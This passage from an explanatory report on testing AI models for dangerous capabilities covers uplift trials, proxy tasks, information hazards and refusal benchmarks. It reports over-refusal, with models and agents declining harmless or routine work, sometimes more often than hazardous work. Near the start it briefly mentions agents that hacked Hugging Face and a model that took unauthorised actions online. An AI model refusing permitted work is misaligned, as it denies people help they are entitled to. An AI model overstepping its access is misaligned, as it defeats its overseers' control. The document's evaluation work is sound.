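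Outsiders have checked only part of this account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

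Some tests need a live internet connection, so the sandbox can't always be sealed. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For such tests, Anthropic first wants to establish whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

### Naming the stage without the method

Testers can usually publish the name of a scenario's stage even when they can't publish its task. Pellow's testers could report that they tested whether two outsiders, with ninety minutes and one letter each, could convince a bookkeeper. They could also report that she and her colleagues accepted 5 of 20 letters written without a chatbot and 9 of 20 written with one. A reader could judge the test from that without seeing the letters.

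The same approach works for more serious harms. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one biology test as relevant mainly to the "ideation and design phases" of an attack, which places the test without explaining how to carry out those phases. Ackerman and colleagues publish the names of their categories and elements, which they consider too general to reveal anything new. They restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

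Broad names do lose information. The production category contains 20 tasks, so readers can't tell from a "production" score whether the model helped with a trivial task or the hardest one. Because every question belongs to a particular task, element and category, a public report could partly fix this by giving each task a meaningless code number. A vetted reviewer with the full list could then look up which tasks the model had helped with.

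## What can stand in for dangerous material in a test?

Testers could give volunteers a chatbot and a pathogen to learn whether the chatbot would help a novice grow it. This would endanger the volunteers and everyone near them, and it could break national security laws or weapons treaties. The results could also be an information hazard. Bengio and colleagues consider the legal risk especially high in uplift trials. Governments often classify the relevant data, particularly data on how states use AI, so outside researchers can't easily check their assumptions against real programmes.

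Researchers use proxy tasks in place of dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues give making medicines and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. A proxy task is informative if people succeed or fail at it for the same reasons as at the dangerous task. No proxy matches the dangerous task in every way, so testers need to know which of its difficulties theirs leaves out.

### Harmless laboratory work

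Harmless laboratory work is the closest substitute for dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get *E. coli* bacteria to produce a small marker protein, and an instrument checked whether they had succeeded. The task requires careful handling and clean technique, which an attacker would also need. Only ten people took part, too few to show whether AI helped.

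Work of this kind includes the physical difficulties that a written test leaves out. For example, a participant can follow every instruction and still contaminate a dish. But such work doesn't test whether an attacker could obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention, because the laboratory supplies them.

Harmless procedures are also far better documented than dangerous ones, since students practise them regularly. This could bias the result in either direction. AI may look less useful than it would be to an attacker, because the comparison group can find a good video instead, or more useful, because its training data cover common procedures well.

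### Questions about knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark from 2024, replaces the dangerous task with multiple-choice questions about precursor knowledge, which is what someone would need to know before attempting the task. The biology part has 1,273 questions and the chemistry part has 408. A similar test for the Pellow Joinery case might use questions about how firms approve a supplier's new bank details instead of a request for the false letter.

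Such questions don't show whether anyone could use the knowledge. Ho and Berg, who examined developers' biological tests for the research group Epoch AI, thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. They suggest this is because WMDP's makers wanted it mainly for developing ways to make models "unlearn" hazardous information. By mid-2025 leading models already answered most of its questions correctly, so WMDP is now mostly of historical interest.

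The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory practice. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, based its 322 questions on problems that virologists meet in their experiments, often with an image to interpret, and wrote them so that nobody could simply look up the answers. Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and consider this test much more informative than WMDP.

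The low expert score is partly due to strict marking. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

SecureBio restricts access to the questions, which keeps practical advice away from attackers and the answers out of future models' training data. But it also means most outsiders can't judge whether the questions are realistic or the marking is fair. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio also has entirely non-public test sets and licenses its tests to several leading AI companies. They acknowledge that how scores translate into real-world risk is still an open question.

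### Invented companies, simulated networks and placeholders

Fraud tests can use invented organisations, such as Pellow Joinery and Tolver Timber. The bookkeepers' judgement is real, but nobody loses money and the testers can publish everything. However, a real firm leaves years of traces, including old job adverts, customer complaints and photographs of staff at trade fairs, and most of them are useless to a fraudster. Pellow's volunteers get a folder that somebody has already sorted. If AI would mainly help by searching through unsorted material, the test will miss that help. Testers can partly fix this by adding irrelevant and outdated documents to the folder.

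An invented firm can also look fake, because an AI agent that searches the web for Pellow Joinery will find no trace of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so an artificial setting may change the behaviour the testers want to measure.

Simulated computer networks lose less realism than most substitutes because they can run the same software as a real company's network. If an agent breaks into a simulated server, the same steps should work on a real one with the same settings. Success is also easy to define, for instance as retrieving a hidden file.

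The surroundings are harder to copy. Suppose a tester builds a network of twelve machines and plants a weakness on four of them. An agent may find a way in within an hour, but a real company might have 4,000 machines and a security team that notices failed logins, so a simulation without defenders probably exaggerates what an attacker could do. A simulation may also understate it, because real networks contain forgotten accounts and careless mistakes that the tester didn't think to include.

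Placeholders are the simplest substitute. Testers replace a sensitive term with a neutral label such as "Agent X", so that more people can safely read the scenario and the results. The label preserves the structure of the problem, so a model can still plan a schedule or spot a contradiction. But the model can't draw on anything specific to the real agent, so the test may understate the model's knowledge.

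Placeholders are particularly bad for testing safeguards. A filter that looks for the names of dangerous agents won't find one in "Agent X", so it will appear to fail. To avoid this, most staff can work with the placeholder version while a few vetted testers insert the real term on a secure system. The rest of the text also needs checking, since a specialist may be able to work out the missing word from context.

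### Two trials with novices

Two uplift trials published in 2026 used different substitutes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The novices worked on written and computing problems. (This Zhang is not the author of the attacker taxonomy.) In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices did harmless work in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran that trial, the largest of its kind.

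| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 biology novices | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Work | Eight sets of biology problems | Five laboratory tasks |
| Groups | 10 people alternated between AI and internet only; 47 worked under one condition | Random assignment: 77 with AI and internet, 76 with internet only |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
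| AI | Several leading models of 2025, with safeguards | Leading models of mid-2025, without safety filters |
| Main result | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the three core tasks |

The fourfold figure from Zhang and colleagues (4.16) is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, with AI to those without it. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, which is still a large increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

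Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The results on the written sets also come from just ten novices, who each answered many questions. That is enough to show that a large effect exists, but not to estimate its size reliably among novices in general.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology set, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%, so people evidently rejected or spoiled many good answers. Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the back-and-forth between person and model, but a few participants had found questions from that set online, which may be a simpler explanation. Keeping the test questions secret avoids this problem.

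AI made no clear difference on one set, a long virology problem for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right source, though part of the instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to help.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This is weaker evidence than 89.6% saying it was easy, since people who don't mention an obstacle may not have met one or may not have thought it worth mentioning.

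The laboratory trial was stricter, because Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and the people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. The tasks were measuring small volumes, growing cells, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using one that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals without instructions, and nobody helped them.

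Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Of the AI users, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the four tasks after the first, more AI users than non-users reached the step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but the interval includes no effect and some harm.

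The trial had too few successes to support firm conclusions about the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters also overestimated the success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The forecasts averaged 12% without AI and 27% with it, according to Hong and colleagues.

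### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

The two trials seem to disagree. Converted from odds to accuracy, the 95% interval from Zhang and colleagues implies that AI made novices between about 2.4 and 5.3 times as accurate. The upper end of the laboratory estimate is only 2.62. The comparison is rough because answering a question and completing a task are different kinds of success, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

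The obvious explanation is that AI supplies written knowledge, while laboratory work also needs tacit knowledge. Some of the evidence fits this. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. AI users also became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them.

The results for growing cells fit less well. Experts had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that critics lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without, but needs years to learn to diagnose a new kind of failure. In their view, the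 simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

They are probably right about single techniques, but combining techniques is harder. Even with a fully equipped laboratory, 144 of the 153 participants failed to finish the three core tasks in eight weeks.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) also found direct evidence that bad written advice was part of the problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, looking at a step in the cloning task that requires no manual skill: choosing the right materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several items, only some of them correct. In their last attempts, only 33 used the right materials, and four of those used them with the wrong method.

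Twelve people succeeded at the task. That is a 21% success rate for the hands-on part among the original 56, or 41% among the 29 who had a workable plan. The 41% may be too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who planned well were probably also more careful at the bench. Even so, about half of the 60 had failed before their manual skill could matter.

This makes the two trials easier to reconcile. Faulty written knowledge held people back in the laboratory too, because the models gave wrong advice and novices couldn't tell. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that when participants with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions and know which details to include. A novice may not know what to ask, so a model that answers an expert's question correctly can still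 mislead a beginner.

Better models could therefore help novices more, even if people's manual skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they cope better with poorly written questions. But models still don't plan reliably. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested models on ordinary cloning work. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of attempts at developing a full protocol.

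After ten attempts per task, the model had not solved 14 of the 50 protocol tasks. If every attempt at every task had a 27% chance of success, only about two tasks would remain unsolved. The failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and an attacker couldn't overcome them just by asking again. According to *BenchBench-Cloning*, the failures are often near misses that an experienced biologist would catch, but a novice wouldn't.

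A new laboratory trial would show how much the improvement matters, but such trials are slow. METR (2026), which took part in Active Site's trial, says four leading models came out during that trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money and suggests running a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between. This seems sensible for models that a company can still restrict, but not for open-weight ones.

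### From the proxy to the threat

Ho and Berg asked in June 2025 whether AI companies' biological tests measure the risk that an amateur could build a weapon. Four of the eight developers they looked at had apparently published nothing about such tests. Among the others, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

They mainly argue that we learn more from a bad score than from a good one, because a model that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at answering questions.

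Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose one model in five could really help an amateur build a weapon. Of the dangerous models, 95% pass a certain benchmark, but so do 60% of the harmless ones. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passes, is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.28$$

A pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%, while a fail lowers it to 3%. If models improve until 95% of the harmless ones pass as well, testers learn nothing from a pass, because the chance stays at 20%. Most public biology benchmarks have similarly become ambiguous now that models do well on them, though low scores used to be reassuring.

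The companies' private tests might be better, but Ho and Berg found them too poorly described to judge. For example, Anthropic reported an uplift trial in which people with only the internet scored 25%, and one of its thresholds for serious risk seemed to be five times that. That would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100%, and Anthropic hadn't said where it ended. Ho and Berg accept that secrecy can prevent harm, but knowing the top of a scale wouldn't help an attacker, so preventing harm can't explain every omission.

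People who doubt that AI adds much biological risk object that the tests don't account for manual skill or for the need for a laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg consider both objections valid but not decisive, since many people already have access to laboratories and virologists don't treat manual skill as the main obstacle. They conclude that the tests make the risk plausible without giving strong evidence for it, and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards as a precaution.

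AI companies don't appear to have answered this analysis directly. The laboratory trial is the best response, because it tests manual skill, which earlier tests mostly left out. It doesn't answer the objection about laboratories, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials. METR adds that the trial addresses only one threat model, novices doing known laboratory work, and that testing whether AI helps teams of experts with new designs would be much harder.

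Ho and Berg had warned that even a laboratory trial could mislead in both directions, and Active Site's trial shows how. It may overstate what novices could achieve, because participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. It may also understate what they could achieve, because participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask questions on internet forums, limits that a determined attacker wouldn't face. Four in ten of the AI users also never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, which a more practised user would probably have done.

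The trial is therefore better evidence about what difference AI made under these conditions than about whether a novice could build a weapon. The second question also requires evidence about how attackers would get a laboratory, how long they would persist, and whether the dangerous work is harder than the harmless version. Repeating the same proxy test with newer models wouldn't provide that evidence.

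### When the test material is itself illegal

Child sexual abuse imagery presents a different problem because a tester who gets a model to generate it can end up with illegal material. In the UK and the US, it is a crime to possess such images, including many that are AI-generated.

Testers can work indirectly, without creating any child abuse images. They can disconnect the image model and count how many harmful requests its filters block. They can compare training data with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images, so that a computer finds matches without anyone having to look. Or they can check whether a model makes sexual images of adults at all. If it can't, that is fairly reassuring, but if it can, the test doesn't settle whether it would also make such images of children.

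All of these leave out what the model would produce if its filters failed. This matters most for open-weight models, since users can remove the filters. Clean training data might not be enough to stop a model from producing abuse images, according to Tech Policy Press, an American publication.

The UK has decided to allow some direct testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers authorise organisations to test AI systems for this material. When the government proposed the change, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that it would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), he describes it as a defence for "authorised persons". A company that tests without authorisation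 therefore still risks prosecution, even if its intentions are good.

The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools built to generate abuse images, and the testing defence can cover possession of such tools. Some parts of the Act did not take effect when it became law, and the published text marked this offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. A tester has to check that the relevant provisions are in force and that ministers have authorised the organisation.

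American testers have less protection. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but Tech Policy Press reports that the exemptions don't protect anyone from the stricter federal laws. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told the publication that red-teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs", while criminals aren't restricted in this way. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution for this testing.

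A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim addresses child sexual abuse images in training data and would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. That protection could make it safer to search a dataset, but it wouldn't let anyone test what a finished model can produce.

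The British approach could also show how accurate the indirect tests are. An authorised organisation could run them first and then compare their predictions with what the model does, a comparison nobody can lawfully make for biological weapons.

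## What makes a detail too operational to write down?

Testers who use harmless stand-ins still have to describe the real danger, perhaps in a scenario, a scoring guide or a report. Some of that description may be operational detail, but specific information, such as a bus timetable, can be harmless. The danger also depends on whether the detail is new, what a reader could combine it with, how bad the harm would be, who lacks the information, and whether defenders could act on it.

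### Six factors

Specific information saves the reader work. A fraudster who reads that some firms don't check new bank details still has nearly everything to do, but a list of those firms would leave him much less. The form of the information matters too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that an AI paper's ideas, code and trained model help different people. Experts can rebuild the code from the paper, so releasing the code mainly helps the less skilled. Releasing the trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

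A detail is new to the extent that it adds to what people can already find. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. The risk can change over time. Genetic sequences that were of little use to an attacker when scientists published them became more hazardous as it got easier to build an organism from its sequence.

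Scattered facts can also become more hazardous when someone assembles them. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece matters less if many others are missing, and the piece hardest to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be a technique, tacit knowledge, or the selection of facts itself, so a review that puts ten public facts in the right order could be more hazardous than any of its sources. This is why Ackerman and colleagues publish their general headings for a biological attack but restrict the ordered list of tasks.

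Severity affects how much weight the other factors deserve. A small chance of helping someone start a pandemic is worse than a near certainty of helping with one £23,000 fraud.

The risk also depends on who lacks the information. The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing an easily rediscovered fact if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states. The same fact could be hazardous if there are many unskilled attackers, because some of them would never have worked it out. Information is particularly hazardous when it replaces something else an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment.

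Finally, defenders may be able to act on the information, and a fix within a week would be a benefit to weigh against the hazard. A warning mostly informs attackers when defenders already know about the problem or can't do anything about it.

### The case for holding back

Nobody can measure most of these factors precisely. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating the hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

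Lewis and colleagues discuss a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers, looking for a way to control mice, altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that a similar change to smallpox, a related virus, might defeat the smallpox vaccine. Defenders replied that publishing the paper warned other scientists who might have made the same discovery by accident. The paper also prompted work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the reasons for publishing must be stronger when the worst case threatens civilisation. This is sensible, but an editor would still have to judge how strong those reasons must be.

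Even a general warning can do harm. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Geneva Protocol's public rejection of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and went on to develop its own. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme.

Caution matters more when many people could publish the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates, imperfectly, whether publishing a fact would do more good than harm. The fact becomes public as soon as one of them decides to publish it, so the least cautious person decides for all. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

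Suppose that publication would in fact be harmful, and that each person has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The probability that at least one of $N$ people publishes is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

In one of their examples, $p$ is about 0.16, so a single person would publish 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even if nobody in the group is reckless or selfish. They give the hydrogen bomb as a possible real case. Perhaps four governments knew how it worked in the late 1970s, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

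The formula assumes that people make independent errors. Colleagues who trained together and read the same papers probably make similar mistakes, which would weaken the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can discuss the decision first, although the discussion may spread the fact. They can treat other people's silence as evidence, because if several experts know something and none has published it, perhaps they had a reason. They can also defer to a rule or a vote. With the same $p$, a majority of five people would wrongly favour publication about 3% of the time, while at least one of five people acting alone would publish 58% of the time.

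### The case for publishing

The curse also applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if any one person can block a decision, the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. Suppose a report is worth publishing, but each of ten reviewers has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If each has a veto, there is an 82% chance that someone will block it.

Unnecessary secrecy can do damage, partly because it hides errors. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited who could work on the treatment or check the finding. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. The researchers had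 acted responsibly, but their caution made it harder to discover that the threat was smaller than they thought.

AI tests can contain mistakes too. Ho and Berg could spot the apparently impossible threshold in Anthropic's uplift trial only because the company had published the figures behind it.

Defenders may also need the same facts as attackers. In 2011, two research groups reported that they had made a dangerous bird flu virus spread between mammals in the laboratory. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, since the natural virus had already killed hundreds of people. Lewis and colleagues point out that publication helps a deliberate attacker, but secrecy makes it harder to prepare for a natural outbreak.

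Saying that the material is already public is a weak defence of publishing it if an expert needed three months to assemble it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could make that argument at once. They suggest asking what decision you would want the whole field to make.

The history of whistleblowing is a harder objection to the advice to defer to others. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that a fair vote might have included outsiders. The second reply is stronger because an institution's own staff are poor judges of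 whether to expose it. Whistleblowing also rarely requires operational detail. An employee can reveal that a company ignored an alarming test result without revealing the method that produced it.

Trying to keep information secret late can draw attention to it, as the attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did. Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding early how to handle hazardous results, ideally before the work begins.

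### Why disclosure helps more in software than in biology

Security researchers routinely publish software flaws, usually after giving the maker time to fix them. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, critics borrowed arguments from this practice. Shevlane and Dafoe think the practice works because of features of software that other fields may not share.

| What someone discloses | What defenders can do | How the remedy spreads |
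|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Write a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A weakness in master-key locks, published in 2003 | Give up master keys | One building at a time |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if they can | One patient at a time |
| How to imitate a voice with AI | Stop trusting familiar voices | Everyone changes a habit |

A software patch usually removes the flaw completely. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret may not protect anyone for long. Neither point applies well to dangerous viruses, because some are very hard to vaccinate against and fewer people could discover how to make them. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because the design of a uranium enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

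Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is more like the lock example than the software one. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice to trick a company into sending money. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to listen in on calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this isn't a general argument for secrecy.

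Their reasoning supports looking at the particular weakness more than at the field. A flaw in a DNA supplier's order-screening software is a biological risk, but the supplier can patch it like any other software. Some software flaws are in old machines that nobody updates, so publishing the details of those is more like publishing the weakness in the locks.

### Where BioTIER draws the line

These factors don't add up to a score, so someone has to decide where to draw the line. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) did this for biology in *BioTIER*. Their benchmark tests whether AI models refuse dangerous questions and answer harmless ones. They first sorted biological topics into three sets according to the effect on biosecurity, the potential for misuse and the scientific need. Fifteen specialists with doctorates then wrote 542 prompts, each of which had to pass three rounds of review.

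| Set | Content | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very small part of biology that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, except vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, plus general or well-known facts about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

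Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the first set from their models' training data. For the second set, they acknowledge that checking users is difficult, because scientists can share passwords and a genuine scientist may have bad intentions.

The subject alone doesn't determine whether a detail is too operational. Of the 144 prompts that models should answer, 60 cover topics close to the boundary, such as virology and the history of biological weapons, but at a general level. A list of forbidden names doesn't determine it either, since fewer than half of the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets involve a pathogen or toxin on the official control lists that the benchmark uses.

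An author can't check who reads a public report the way a company can check who uses its chatbot. Such a report should therefore leave out anything that BioTIER would reserve for verified scientists, even if most readers would have a good use for it.

Marshall and colleagues ran the prompts on 52 models, which refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the restricted prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of restricted prompts but also answered the smallest share of harmless ones, at 76.3%. SecureBio's summary of its benchmark, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, attributes such over-refusal mainly to misjudgements near the boundary. Some of these may be reasonable disagreements, because the specialists' own classification is also least certain there.

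A model can become stricter without becoming less useful. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the restricted prompts to refusing 73.5%, while the number of harmless prompts it answered hardly changed.

Nearly all the models failed on the same topic in the highest-risk set, and most of them answered every prompt about it. Marshall and colleagues report this failure but replace the topic's name with a code. Developers can request access to the prompts to identify the topic and fix the problem, while other readers learn only that the problem exists.

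The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. SecureBio argues that strict safeguards on one model offer little practical security when a similarly capable model answers freely. An author still has reason to withhold detail, because an expert's report that confirmed which answers were correct could add a great deal. The benchmark records whether a model gives a substantive answer, but not whether the answer is right, and novices in Active Site's laboratory trial often couldn't recognise bad advice.

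### What a high refusal rate can hide

A refusal rate on its own reveals little about whether a model can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. Youden's J does this better. It is the share of hazardous requests that a model refuses minus the share of safe requests that it refuses:

$$J = \frac{\text{hazardous requests refused}}{\text{all hazardous requests}} - \frac{\text{safe requests refused}}{\text{all safe requests}}$$

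A model that refuses every hazardous request and no safe ones scores 1. A model that refuses at random scores about 0, however often it refuses. A negative score means the model refuses safe requests more often than hazardous ones.

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 requests for a letter announcing new bank details, 40 from fraudsters and 60 from genuine suppliers.

| | Fraudulent requests refused | Honest requests refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
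|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 38 of 40 (95%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 92% | 0.05 |
| Second chatbot | 32 of 40 (80%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 35% | 0.75 |

The first chatbot seems much safer if we only know the overall rates, but it distinguishes fraudsters from suppliers only slightly better than if it refused 92% of requests without reading them. However, it helps only two fraudsters, while the second chatbot helps eight. J gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may be acceptable for invoice fraud. If the 40 requests were about starting a pandemic, the second chatbot's six extra failures could easily matter more than the first's 51 extra refusals of honest users. J measures how well a chatbot tells the two groups apart, but a developer still has to decide which mistakes are worse.

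Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, calculated J for 19 models. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, making 141 prompts. The first version concerns a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. The task stays the same, so any difference in refusals should come from the protein. Here J compares the third version with the first.

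| Model | Overall refusal rate | Refusals, controlled pathogen or toxin | Refusals, human protein | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 32.9% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most overall but barely distinguished between the versions. Grok 4.20 had the best J with half the refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.5 both refused all of the riskiest prompts, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless ones.

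These scores depend on what counts as hazardous. A request to design something that binds to a toxin may well come from a person developing an antidote, and the prompts in the third version do have a legitimate research purpose. A model that helps isn't clearly wrong. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Each had to meet five criteria:

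- It concerns a high-risk organism or toxin.
- It explicitly aims to make something more harmful.
- It asks for a procedure or something else the user could act on.
- It has no defensive or medical purpose.
- It is specific enough that informed reviewers would agree on a refusal.

When these prompts are used as the hazardous ones, J for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super rises from 0.064 to 0.889. The model refuses blatant requests but helps with most ambiguous ones, which might be what a developer wants. Kimi K2.6 still scores only 0.085, because it refuses nearly everything. Weidener and colleagues prefer the first version of J because it is the harder test. The second version is better evidence that a model refuses clear attempts at harm, though 15 prompts is a small sample.

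Some developers now publish results for both harmful and harmless requests. Reflection, an AI company, reports in its *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) that its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. If all the unanswered harmless requests count as refusals, J is about 0.70. The requests cover subjects besides biology, so this figure isn't comparable with those from RefusalBench.

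Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested AI agents on longer tasks. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 whose hazard becomes clear only when someone analyses the attached data. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so J would be negative for those combinations.

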